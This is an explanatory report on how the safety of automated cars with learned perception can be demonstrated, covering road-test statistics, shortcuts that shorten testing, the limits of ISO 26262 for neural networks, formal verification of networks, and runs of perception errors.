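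### Counting hazardous behaviour instead of harm

Most hazardous behaviour does no harm, so a company can shorten the test by counting the behaviour. Annex C shows how to derive an acceptable rate for it. If *A* is the acceptable rate of harm and *R* the acceptable rate of the hazardous behaviour, then

*A* = *R* × *P*(exposure) × *P*(no control) × *P*(severity)

*Exposure* means that the behaviour occurs in surroundings where it can do harm. *No control* means that nobody then prevents the accident, and *severity* means that the accident causes harm of the kind the criterion covers. Each probability applies only to the cases that remain after the previous step.

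Suppose a company allows one injury from false braking per 300 million km. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that a car meets this limit would take 900 million km of driving without such an injury. But the company estimates that another vehicle is close behind in a quarter of all cases of false braking, that its driver fails to stop in a fifth of these, and that a fifth of the resulting collisions injure someone. The three probabilities multiply to 0.01. The company can therefore allow the hazardous behaviour 100 times as often as the harm, or one false braking per 3 million km, which reduces the test distance to 9 million km.

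Nearly all of the reduction in required driving comes from three numbers that Annex C takes as known from field data and the test does not check. Putze and colleagues object that these numbers can depend on the system under test, even when they look like facts about traffic. An ADS that mostly uses motorways will be behind lorries more often than one that takes country roads, and one that works only in traffic jams nearly always has a vehicle close by.

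If the car in the example has another vehicle close behind in half of all cases instead of a quarter, the product is 0.02 and the company may allow only one false braking per 6 million km. The test should then be 18 million km long. If the company doesn't notice the higher share and drives only 9 million km, a system with a false-braking rate just over the true limit has a 22% chance of passing instead of 5%.

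With a learned detector, the link between the triggering condition and the exposure can be hard to spot. Reflections from other vehicles might cause false braking mainly in dense traffic, where someone is also likely to be close behind. Figures on how often ordinary cars have a close follower, however carefully collected, would then understate how often a car has one when it brakes falsely. Retraining the detector could change that frequency again.

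Putze and colleagues found two other errors in the formula. First, it leaves out some of the conditions on which the later probabilities depend. For instance, how badly people are hurt depends on how hard the car braked as well as on whether the driver behind lost control. Second, it covers only one kind of hazardous behaviour at a time. In their example, ice falling from a lorry's roof can hit an automated car because the car followed too closely or because it swerved badly. If the company allows each behaviour the whole risk limit, the total risk could be twice what it meant to accept.

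They propose adding up every known route to the harm:

*P*(*H*) ≤ Σ *P*(*T*) × *P*(*B* | *T*) × *P*(*E* | *B*, *T*) × *P*(*H* | *E*, *B*, *T*)

Here *T* is a triggering condition, *B* a hazardous behaviour, *E* a hazardous event and *H* the harm. The vertical bar means "given", and Σ means adding up over all combinations. This corrects the mathematics, but the company now has to justify four probabilities for each combination. The sum is also correct only if every harm comes from an identified combination. Scenarios nobody has thought of add nothing to the total, although they are the reason ISO 21448 asks for long road tests.

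### Ten ways to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues, who worked with the supplier Continental, looked for every published way to reduce the test distance without lowering the standard of safety, and assessed ten. The ratings below are theirs, with their symbols put into words, and they stress that the ratings are subjective. A range means that the rating depends on how a company applies the approach.

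| Approach | How it saves distance | Can one calculate the saving? | Is the result likely to be valid? | Is it ready to use? | Does it work without access to the system's internals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposing the acceptance criterion | Counts hazardous behaviour instead of harm | Good | Neutral to good | Good | Good |
| Decomposing the hazardous behaviour | Measures triggers and responses separately | Good | Neutral to good | Neutral to good | Poor to good |
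| Redundancy | Tests independent channels one by one | Good | Neutral | Good | Poor |
| Lower certainty | Accepts a larger α or a smaller safety factor | Good | Poor | Good | Good |
| Sequential testing | Evaluates results as they come in | Good | Neutral | Good | Good |
| Bayesian statistics | Adds earlier knowledge to the test results | Good | Poor to good | Poor to good | Good |
| High-yield routes | Favours roads where trouble is likely | Poor to good | Poor | Poor | Neutral to good |
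| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolates from near misses | Good | Poor to good | Neutral | Poor to good |
| Virtual road test | Replays recorded drives | Good | Neutral | Poor | Poor |
| Scenario-based testing | Tests selected situations | Neutral to good | Neutral | Neutral | Poor to good |

*Decomposing the hazardous behaviour* separates how often a triggering condition occurs from how often the system fails when it does. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) uses the example of a car that must brake for stationary objects on its road. If such an object appears every 100 km and the company allows one late or missed detection per 30 million km, the system may fail in at most one of 300,000 encounters. Showing this with 95% confidence requires 900,000 encounters without a failure. Collecting them on the road would still take 90 million km, so the company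 gains only if it can obtain the encounters another way, such as from recordings.

Betschinske and colleagues describe a version for emergency braking that counts false predictions of a collision, most of which do not lead to braking. Because these predictions are more common than false braking, their rate is quicker to estimate. The company still needs to know what share of them makes the car brake. An estimate from recordings made with an older system is valid only if the old and new data contain the same mix of false predictions. Betschinske and colleagues know of no established way to correct for a difference.

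*Sequential testing* allows a company to check the results continuously and stop as soon as they are clear enough to pass or fail the system. Its main advantage is that one event does not force the company to start again from zero. It rarely reduces the minimum test length. To do so at 99% confidence, the company would have to accept a chance of about 92% or more that a good enough system fails the test.

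With *extreme value analysis*, engineers measure how close the car came to an accident and extrapolate from the closest calls to actual collisions. Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung and colleagues obtained collision rates consistent with traffic statistics this way, from much less driving than the ordinary test needs. The results depended heavily on how they measured closeness. Near misses may also not reveal some failures of learned perception. A car that detects pedestrians late will have many narrow gaps before its first collision, but a car that fails to detect one particular kind of pedestrian might have normal gaps until it hits someone.

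A company could also test its cars on *high-yield routes*, where trouble is more likely, and then correct the result for the unusual mix of roads. Betschinske and colleagues found no one who had worked out such a correction for road tests. The exception is that a company can safely leave out conditions in which the function is always switched off. A *virtual road test* replays recorded sensor data through new software, so the company doesn't have to repeat the drive after each change. It works much less well when the sensors change, since a camera in a different position would have recorded different images. Many researchers support *scenario-based testing*, but there is no accepted way to convert a number of scenarios into kilometres.

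They judge that none of the ten approaches can fully replace road testing, and that none has both broad acceptance and complete rules for its use. Even the approaches that need no further research lack practical guidance. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, an ISO document on the safety of automated driving systems, which suggested that level 3 systems need about as much test driving as current level 2 systems. Yet if a company derives the distance for higher levels in the same way as for level 2, the result is too long to drive. The distance suggested in the draft may be the most that industry can manage, but that doesn't show it is enough to prove the claim.

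### Starting from what the company already believes

A 95% confidence level does not mean that the car has a 95% probability of being safe. Calculating that probability requires Bayesian statistics, which starts with a probability assigned before the test, the *prior*, and updates it with the results.

The choice of prior can change the distance greatly. If the company treats all rates as equally plausible in advance, it gets the Annex C formula again and needs 275 million miles. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates near zero. This reduces the distance from 3.0 / *A* to 1.92 / *A*, which is 176 million miles, even though the cars are no safer. Betschinske and colleagues therefore recommend treating all rates as equally plausible until there is an agreed method for putting earlier knowledge into the prior.

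Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, offer a more careful way to use such knowledge, called *conservative Bayesian inference*. An assessor needs to state only a belief she can defend, rather than a whole prior. In their example, she is 90% sure that the car is 100 times as safe as human drivers and leaves the other 10% of her belief unspecified. The researchers then prove which prior consistent with this belief gives the most pessimistic answer.

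When there are no deaths, the worst case puts the entire 10% just on the wrong side of the human death rate, because a barely unsafe car is the hardest to expose. After *n* miles without a death, the probability that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is then approximately

θ exp(−ε*n*) / [θ exp(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ) exp(−*pn*)]

where θ is 0.9, *p* is the human death rate and ε is a hundredth of it. After 69 million miles, a car at the human rate would have a 47% chance of having had no deaths, and the much safer car a 99% chance. The formula gives 0.893 / (0.893 + 0.047), or 95%. So 69 million miles are enough, a quarter of the distance in the RAND calculation. If the assessor is only 10% sure at the start, she needs 476 million.

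The mathematics is sound and, unlike a convenient standard prior, makes the assumption visible, but the 90% belief still has to be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems that can stop the car. These may need no machine learning, so engineers could verify them by conventional means. That is plausible for a subsystem that checks whether the brakes respond, but much less plausible for one that must stop the car when the main system misses a pedestrian, because the subsystem has to detect the pedestrian too.

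After one death, the ordinary test needs about 1.15 billion miles to support a claim of at most 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. The conservative method needs 3.9 billion, even with the 90% belief. It also cannot justify claiming a death rate lower than the assessor's original goal, however far the cars drive without a death.

### Ultra-high reliability

The problem is older than automated cars. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini in London and Butler and Finelli at NASA separately argued that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability required of the most critical software. Strigini also helped develop the conservative method.

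They were concerned with systems such as flight controls. Putze and colleagues note that catastrophic failures in civil aviation must occur less than once in a billion hours. By the formula above, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. A thousand aircraft flying nonstop would need about 340 years.

Littlewood and Strigini also showed that if an assessor starts with no preference among possible failure rates and sees a system run for a time *t* without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* without failing is only one half. A fleet that has driven 275 million miles with no deaths therefore has an even chance of at least one death in the next 275 million. This is still better than human drivers, who would cause about three deaths over that distance.

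The conclusion for aircraft was that confidence in such systems has to come mostly from how engineers design and verify them, with testing as a supplement. Zhao and colleagues point out that machine learning rules out most of the established methods for gaining confidence through design and verification, which makes testing more important even though it is weakest here.

The EU's indicative criterion for cars, one death per 10 million hours, is a hundred times less strict than the figure for flight controls. Showing that a car meets it takes 30 million hours of driving without a death. The 200 hypothetical shuttles, which together drive a million hours a year, would still need 30 years.

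### Three assumptions behind the distance

The formula works only if hazardous events occur at a constant rate, so that every kilometre carries the same risk and one event does not make another more likely. Zhao and colleagues accept this as a reasonable approximation in many practical cases. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) mentions a common alternative, the Poisson-Gamma model, which lets the rate vary. The constant-rate assumption is most doubtful when a whole fleet runs the same software. If a city puts up 500 new signs that the detector mistakes for vehicles, cars all over the city will start braking falsely in the same week, even if the fleet had already driven millions of kilometres without a hazardous event.

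The test routes must also be representative of how customers will use the car. If a system brakes falsely ten times as often in rain, and customers do 10% of their driving in rain but the test drivers only 2%, the false-braking rate will be about 38% lower in the test than in use. A system just over the limit then has a 16% chance of passing, instead of the 5% the company calculated. The company can easily correct for rain by using weather records, but for conditions that no one knows to be important, it can only try to drive where and when its customers will. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) examines how faithful such data must be in general.

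Finally, the *software must not change*. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested, and that each new version needs some road testing of its own. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much a company would need if it had driven 69 million miles without a death and then updated the software. If the company is 99% sure that the new version is no more dangerous, it needs another 19 million miles to make the same claim. If it is only 80% sure, it needs another 170 million, more than twice the original test.

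Developers often retrain learned systems. If the RAND fleet of 100 cars received new software every six weeks, each version would drive about 2.5 million miles. With no deaths, those miles would support a claim that the death rate is at most 119 per 100 million miles, a limit over 100 times the human rate. To claim a lower rate, the company has to argue that evidence from earlier versions still applies, which is harder after retraining than after a change to a few lines of hand-written code.

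## Why can a deep network not be checked against a specification?

Road tests alone are not enough for a safety case, so much of the confidence has to come from how engineers design and check the software. They check hand-written code by comparing it with its specification. This comparison is difficult for a deep network because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like or read from the weights what the network has learned.

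### How engineers check ordinary software

Suppose a car has to brake when it is less than 1.2 seconds from hitting the vehicle ahead. A programmer writes a rule that divides the gap by the closing speed and brakes if the result is below 1.2. Engineers *trace* the rule to the requirement, which shows that the requirement has been implemented and why the code is there. They *review* it, and a good reviewer will ask what happens when the closing speed is zero. They also measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code that the tests have run. One test at 1.1 seconds and another at 1.3 cover both outcomes of the rule. If the tests never run some other piece of code, the engineers have to find out what it is for.

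Part 6 of ISO 26262 organizes software development as a V. Engineers work down the left side, refining the safety requirements into an architecture and then into small units of code. They then work up the right side, testing the units and then the assembled software against the matching level on the left. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) explain in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that the V assumes each component's behavior has been fully specified, so that engineers can verify each refinement against that specification. Spanfelner and colleagues had pointed out this assumption in 2012.

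### What remains of these checks for a network

Engineers can check the program that runs a pedestrian detector like any other code. But this code only multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero. The same code could detect pedestrians or sort tomatoes, depending on the weights.

| Check | Hand-written braking rule | Trained pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing | An engineer can point to the line that meets the requirement | No particular weights correspond to "report pedestrians within 23 metres" |
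| Review | A reviewer can spot the division by zero | A reviewer sees millions of numbers |
| Structural coverage | Two tests cover both outcomes, and unused code stands out | A single image runs nearly all the code, whatever the network has learned |

Engineers can define stricter kinds of coverage, such as requiring every *neuron* (each number that a layer computes) to be zero in one test and positive in another. A modest set of images may meet this requirement, but 300 neurons can be zero or positive in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number, and the network may treat an image differently in each.

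Salay and colleagues reviewed the 75 software techniques in Part 6 of ISO 26262. Of these, 34 apply to single units of code, and about 40% of the 34 make no sense for a learned component, such as the rule against using a variable name for more than one thing. Others carry over unchanged, mostly those that treat the unit as a black box, such as testing inputs at the edge of the permitted range. Some need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues go through the code together. The highly recommended techniques that carry over unchanged belong mostly to the lower integrity levels, so they give the least help with components whose malfunction would be most dangerous.

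Salay and colleagues suggest that ISO should state the purpose a technique must serve instead of requiring a specific technique. For example, the rule about variable names exists to help people understand the code and find bugs, so ISO could ask for any accepted technique that makes an implementation clearer. This is sensible, but someone still has to find such a technique for a network with millions of weights. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), applies this approach to each requirement of Part 6 and adds new requirements to fill gaps.

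Retraining makes the problem worse. When hand-written code changes, engineers can review the lines that differ. Training can produce a different network even from the same data, and two networks that behave alike may have very different weights. What engineers learned about the old network's internals may therefore not apply to the new one.

The difficulty is greatest for *end-to-end* driving, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Lane detection and path planning are not separate components. An engineer may be able to identify parts of the trained network that do these jobs, but according to Salay and colleagues, a slightly different training set can rearrange them arbitrarily. In 2017 they recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end designs.

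ISO has since taken up the subject in ISO/PAS 8800, its 2024 specification for AI in vehicles. The August 2024 draft has an annex called "ISO 26262 gap analysis for ML", with about six pages on adapting Part 6. Another annex covers identifying software units within systems based on neural networks, the step that Salay and colleagues had found doubtful for end-to-end designs. Both annexes are informative, meaning they offer guidance but set no requirements. ISO also notes that ISO 26262 is sufficient as it stands for some AI technology.

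Nolte and colleagues quote ISO/PAS 8800's definition of an AI model as a construct that produces predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". They favor this definition because it separates learned systems from those that follow written rules. The definition also means that any component in the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 does not meet the assumption behind the V-model.

### Why "pedestrian" has no complete definition

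A better specification would be hard to write. A company could define a pedestrian as an upright figure between 0.8 and 2.2 metres tall, with a head and two legs, but this leaves out people in wheelchairs, a child crouching behind a ball, and someone whose long coat hides their legs. Each exception needs another rule, and the rules contain words like "head", which the company would then have to define in terms of pixels.

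Salay and colleagues suspect that "pedestrian" may be impossible to specify completely, even with more effort. They cite psychological research suggesting that rules can capture human categories only partially, and that people also rely on examples. If so, a learned component may be the only practical way to recognise a pedestrian.

The examples come from the training set, which serves as a partial, implicit specification. If the people who label the images mark a man pushing a bicycle as a cyclist, the company has specified that he is one, perhaps without anyone having decided it. The training set also leaves the correct output unspecified for nearly all possible images. A greyscale image of 50 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness can take about 10¹²⁰⁴¹ forms, and a company might label a million of them.

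Checking the network against its labelled training set proves little, because training adjusts the weights to reproduce those labels as closely as possible. Agreement with them is therefore not independent confirmation. Companies test on images held back from training instead, but the results are statistics about a sample, which are weaker evidence than a check against a definition.

Salay and colleagues point out that the top-level requirement, to identify pedestrians whom the car should avoid harming, is clear enough to trace to a hazard. A company can also specify what data it needs, such as how many images of wheelchair users at night. The gap lies between these two levels, and the company can partly fill it with *partial specifications*. One example from Salay and colleagues is that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet (2.7 metres) tall, which would let the car reject some false detections.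 This rule does not help with missed pedestrians, because the car has no height to check for a person the network does not report.

### How to prove something about a network

Some properties of a network are precise enough to prove. *Formal verification* means proving that a program behaves as required for every input in a defined set, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone has tried. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) states the general problem as deciding whether a network φ sends every input in a set *P* to an output in a set *Q* of acceptable outputs, written φ(*P*) ⊆ *Q*.

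For image networks, the usual property is *local robustness*. Given an image *x*₀ and a small number ε, the network must assign the correct class of *x*₀ to every image *x* in which no pixel differs from the same pixel in *x*₀ by more than ε.

A network small enough to check by hand shows how a proof works. It has one input, *x*, the change in a pixel's brightness. Its two neurons replace negative numbers with zero, a function called *ReLU* (rectified linear unit):

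*h*₁ = max(0, *x*)

*h*₂ = max(0, −*x*)

score = 3 − *h*₁ − *h*₂

The network reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero. An engineer wants to prove that it still reports one when the brightness changes by up to 2 steps in either direction, so *x* lies between −2 and 2.

*Bound propagation* carries this range through the layers. Each neuron can output anything from 0 to 2, so the score is at least 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, which is too low to prove the property. The score never actually falls to −1, because *h*₁ and *h*₂ cannot both be 2 at once, but the calculation treats them as independent.

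*Branch-and-bound* splits the range and tries again on each part. If *x* is zero or more, *h*₂ is 0 and *h*₁ is at most 2, so the score is at least 1. If *x* is zero or less, *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ is at most 2, so the score is again at least 1. The two cases cover the whole range, so the property holds for every value of *x* in it, including untested ones.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Between −2 and 2, *h*₁ never exceeds the straight line (*x* + 2)/2, and *h*₂ never exceeds (2 − *x*)/2. The two lines sum to 2 because *x* cancels, which proves in a single step that the score is at least 1. The leading tools use bounds of this kind. In large networks these bounds are also too loose, so the tools still have to split, sometimes millions of times.

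If the engineer allowed changes of up to 4 steps, the property would be false, because the score is −1 at *x* = 4. No method could then prove it, but a tool could disprove it by finding such a *counterexample*.

### What the tools can handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the July results of a yearly competition between verification tools. The main track had 3,373 *instances*, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

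The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The following table shows the winner's results on five of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | What may vary | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft which way to turn | 13,000 | Five numbers describing the flight situation | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| MetaRoom | Recognises objects in a room | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Camera position, by around 0.01 mm, or angle | 93 | 6 | 1 |
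| cGAN | Estimates the distance of a vehicle in an artificial image | 0.5 to 68 million | Five numbers that control the image | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Sorts tiny pictures into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Every pixel, slightly | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Certified training | Sorts tiny pictures into 10 or 200 classes | Not stated | Every pixel, slightly | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The cases in the last two benchmarks were chosen to be hard, so the tools can do better on an average picture than these rows suggest. The tools have improved quickly. Checking an ACAS Xu property once took up to several days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now settle all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per property.

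*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) listed two benchmarks closer to driving, traffic sign recognition and an object detector called YOLO, in a secondary track. In 2026 the participants voted to move both to the main track. The YOLO network is still heavily simplified. It takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, whereas a car's camera delivers a million pixels or more.

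Training methods that make networks easier to verify also make them less accurate. One such network reported by Ladner and colleagues classified 83.5% of its test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% were classified correctly and would stay correct under changes of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255. For a network trained to withstand 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks get well over 90% of the same pictures right. A carmaker that chose a more verifiable detector would have to explain why it accepted one that misses more people.

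A company that uses such a proof must also trust the tool that produced it. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winning tool. They want future tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding is another problem. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not quite hold on the car's chip.

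### How hard verification is in theory

For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is *NP-complete*. This means that a counterexample is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one in every network would also quickly solve thousands of other hard problems. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each. One of the competition's benchmarks translates 100 such formulas into networks, each of which has a counterexample if and only if its formula has a solution.

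*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* proves that verification is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that exact verification remains hard when small random noise is added to the weights, although this kind of noise explains why some other algorithms work well in practice.

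Until recently, theorists could say more about how long verification must take. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) derived a minimum running time that rises steeply with the number of inputs and layers. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) derived one for even approximating a network's robustness. Both results assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. Both lower bounds therefore no longer have any support.

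The NP-completeness result does not depend on the hypothesis, so it still holds. It is not known whether NP-complete problems have fast algorithms (the P versus NP question). It is reasonable to expect better provers in the next few years, so it would be unwise to base an argument against learned components on the claim that verification will always be too slow.

### What a faster prover would not solve

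Even if a company had a tool that could prove or disprove any property of any network in a second, it would still have to tell the tool what to prove. The company needs to show that the detector reports a pedestrian in every image that contains one within stopping distance. To state this property formally, it would have to define the set *P* of all such images, and that definition is the specification it lacks.

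Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from an image that a person has already labelled. The traffic sign benchmark shows how little this covers. For each of three networks, it uses three photographs of German signs and lets every pixel change by up to a set limit, which ranges from 1 to 15 brightness steps, giving 45 instances in total. Proofs about these photographs would not have revealed that one of the networks recognises 96.5% of German signs but only 88.2% of Belgian and 81.5% of Chinese ones.

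The same applies to pedestrians. When a woman in a dark coat takes one step in front of a white wall, thousands of pixels change by 100 steps or more. The new image is far outside the set for which the proof holds, although any driver would see the same woman. A proof for a million photographs would still cover only small variations of those photographs.

Some researchers describe the input with a few meaningful quantities instead of pixels. In the cGAN benchmark, a second network generates images of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for its distance and four for the surroundings. A tool can then try to prove that the network being tested estimates the distance correctly for every image generated from a given range of those numbers. This is much closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, and it finds weaknesses in the networks, since the tools refuted 12 of the 21 properties. But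 a proof would apply to real traffic only if the generator could produce every image that a camera might record. The company would need evidence for that, so it would again have to argue that its images represent the road.

The ACAS Xu networks are different because their inputs are a few physical quantities, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft. An engineer can specify which advice is wrong when that aircraft is close and straight ahead. Another benchmark, cersyve, requires proofs that cover every state of a simple control system with two to six variables, and the best tools settled all 12 instances. Formal verification can therefore be strong evidence for a small learned controller that receives distances and speeds. For a camera network, it can support a narrower claim, such as that slight sensor noise does not cause the network to miss known pedestrians.

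### Can engineers explain an error and prove that it is gone?

When a detector misses several people with umbrellas, the company needs to know why. Pavlitska et al. distinguish weaknesses that come from "nurture", such as biased data or poor labels, from those that come from the "nature" of deep networks. Better data can often correct the first kind, but the second is harder to remove. The umbrella problem could be either kind, and the company cannot tell which from the list of missed people.

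*Interpretability* research tries to find out what happens inside a network. ISO's draft lists two interpretability tools among possible measures for safer training. *Saliency maps* colour the pixels that most influenced an output. *Interpretable latent features* are numbers inside the network that engineers can match to familiar things, such as a wheel or a head.

These tools can suggest where to look for failures. If the saliency maps show that the detector relies on heads, an engineer can test it on people whose heads are hidden and collect training images that cover the whole problem.

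Explanation methods such as saliency maps cannot at present be used to certify that retraining has removed a class of errors. A saliency map explains the network's output for one image, and the same network may rely on different pixels in the next. An explanation of the old network may also not hold for the retrained one, which may have found another shortcut. More fundamentally, if the old network missed pedestrians whose heads were hidden, a certificate would have to cover every image of such a pedestrian, and no one can define that set any more precisely than the set of all pedestrians. The engineer can only test the retrained network on many such images and measure its error rate on that sample.

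With ACAS Xu, by contrast, the company could define the class of errors as a range of distances and angles, retrain the network, and rerun the same proof on the new weights. So whether a repair can be proved depends mainly on whether someone can describe the error in terms of the network's inputs.

Recent papers on driving do not suggest that this will change soon. Nolte et al. (2025) still described how to translate a network's inner features into explainable ones as an open research question. Pavlitska et al. (2026) treat the lack of explainability as a hazard because it can hide failures from the people who validate the system. They recommend explanation methods and logging to reduce the risk, but their safety goal is only that engineers should be able to monitor and trace perception failures.

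### The case for judging the whole vehicle

Many engineers think a complete specification is the wrong thing to ask for. No one has a complete specification of "pedestrian" for human drivers, and driving examiners don't trace a learner driver's braking to a requirement. A hand-written detector would have the same gap, because its programmers would have to turn their own incomplete definition into rules. If "pedestrian" cannot be fully specified, requiring a full specification would rule out every system that has to recognise people, learned or not.

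Nolte and colleagues make a version of this argument. They quote Koopman's phrase that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee" and reply that the open world breaks it too. They want engineers to start from the behaviour of the whole vehicle, document their assumptions about the surroundings, and keep checking those assumptions after release.

Useful specifications do exist for the whole vehicle. For example, an EU rule requires that a car travelling at up to 60 km/h not hit a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. The rule does not define a pedestrian in pixels, and a tester can check it with a dummy and a stopwatch, without examining the network. It also gives errors the right priority, because missing a pedestrian for a tenth of a second harms nobody if the car still brakes in time.

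This argument is convincing about what the goal should be, but less convincing about evidence. Nolte and colleagues themselves say that networks are black boxes, which hinders the structural checks engineers apply to other components. When Conrad and Schildbach examined a hand-written motion planner, they could tell from its six-second horizon and some arithmetic that it might not stop in time for a queue. A company with a learned planner might discover the same weakness only when a car drives towards a queue.

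The comparison with human drivers has a similar limit. A driving test can be short because the examiner already knows a great deal about the candidate. A candidate who recognises a pedestrian in a raincoat will also recognise one with an umbrella, so the examiner doesn't need to test both. Nolte and colleagues similarly describe engineering rigour as a way of building a strong prior belief that a system is safe, which tests then confirm or refute. Nobody has such a prior for a new network, so a company that gives up on checking its internal workings has to test it on pedestrians with umbrellas, in raincoats and with boxes on their shoulders, as well as on cases the company has not thought of.

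## Why do good test scores not settle how a network behaves on the road?

A company that cannot check a network against a specification has to test it on images held back from training. A detector can score very well on this test and still be dangerous in traffic, because the score depends on which images the company collected and usually doesn't measure how long each error lasts or whether it could hurt anyone.

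### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a detector misses no pedestrians in 100,000 test encounters. The formula for test distances also applies to encounters. With no misses in *n* independent encounters, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 3/*n*, or 3 in 100,000 here. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same rule to runs of a computer program.

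A car in a busy city centre might pass 100 pedestrians an hour, or 100,000 in 1,000 hours. The perfect result is therefore still consistent with 3 misses in that time. Most would be harmless, because most pedestrians stay on the pavement. But 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day could miss 30 people a day. To support the shuttle company's limit of one miss in a million, the test would need 3 million encounters.

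The claim also covers only encounters like those in the test. If 2,000 of the 100,000 were in rain, the company has shown only that the miss rate in rain is at most 0.15%. At 100 encounters an hour, that rate would allow a miss about every seven hours of driving in rain.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, object to a single failure rate for this reason. Their method divides the ODD into situations, estimates the failure rate in each, and weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs. Rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations. For a learned detector of people, the separate estimates revealed situations where the detector performed poorly and gaps in the data that a single rate had hidden. The drawback is that the method needs a lot of data, since showing that the failure rate is at most 3 in 100,000 in each of eight situations takes 800,000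 encounters.

The encounters must also be independent. Ten pictures of the same pedestrian within a second are hardly ten encounters. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show how much this matters for lidar detectors. The validation part of nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, has 6,019 labelled frames, but they come from only 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each. Showing that an error rate is below 1% takes at least 299 independent samples without an error, so 150 recordings are too few.

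Patel and Jung then tested whether a detector that met an error limit in one condition still met it in another, such as rain. Of their 240 comparisons, 168 gave a clear answer when they treated each frame as independent, but only 5 did when they treated each recording as independent. A company that treats frames as independent can therefore make a small dataset look like strong evidence.

A large sample is also no evidence that the data are good. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses a traffic-cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66%. Because the sample was large, the confidence formula gave an uncertainty of less than 0.1%. The researchers sensibly added more uncertainty by hand, since nobody fully knew how good the dataset was, but no formula determines how much to add.

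### When misses come in runs

A miss rate of 1% per frame does not show how long each run of misses lasts, and a car can usually make up for a brief miss but not for a long one. In a case from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker, which remembers objects from one frame to the next, drops the vehicle after 9 missed frames in a row, and a crash follows once the run reaches 14.

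If the chance of a miss is 1% in any frame, and rises to *q* immediately after another miss, then the chance that 14 given frames are all misses is 0.01 × *q*¹³. Four detectors with the same 99% accuracy per frame can differ enormously:

| Chance of a miss right after a miss (*q*) | Chance that 14 given frames are all misses |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1 in 10²⁸ |
| 50% | 1 in 820,000 |
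| 90% | 1 in 390 |
| 100% (the cause never goes away) | 1 in 100 |

Real errors are rarely independent, because whatever hid the object in one frame, such as a grey wall behind a grey coat, is usually still there in the next. *TRIM* (2026) adds that failures often develop gradually, as an object becomes more hidden or a sensor degrades. They are also silent, because the planning software receives the same input as it would from an empty road.

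*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes long-lasting perception errors in standard datasets. One system missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. Another reported a nonexistent vehicle about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds.

Much shorter gaps can cause crashes. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle in front disappeared from the car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of the motorway runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as newly detected and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. The Uber software in Tempe similarly lost time when it discarded the pedestrian's previous positions.

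Measuring how often the detector misses a pedestrian for the entire last second before the car has to brake would be more useful than measuring accuracy per frame. Each encounter would then count once, however many frames it contains.

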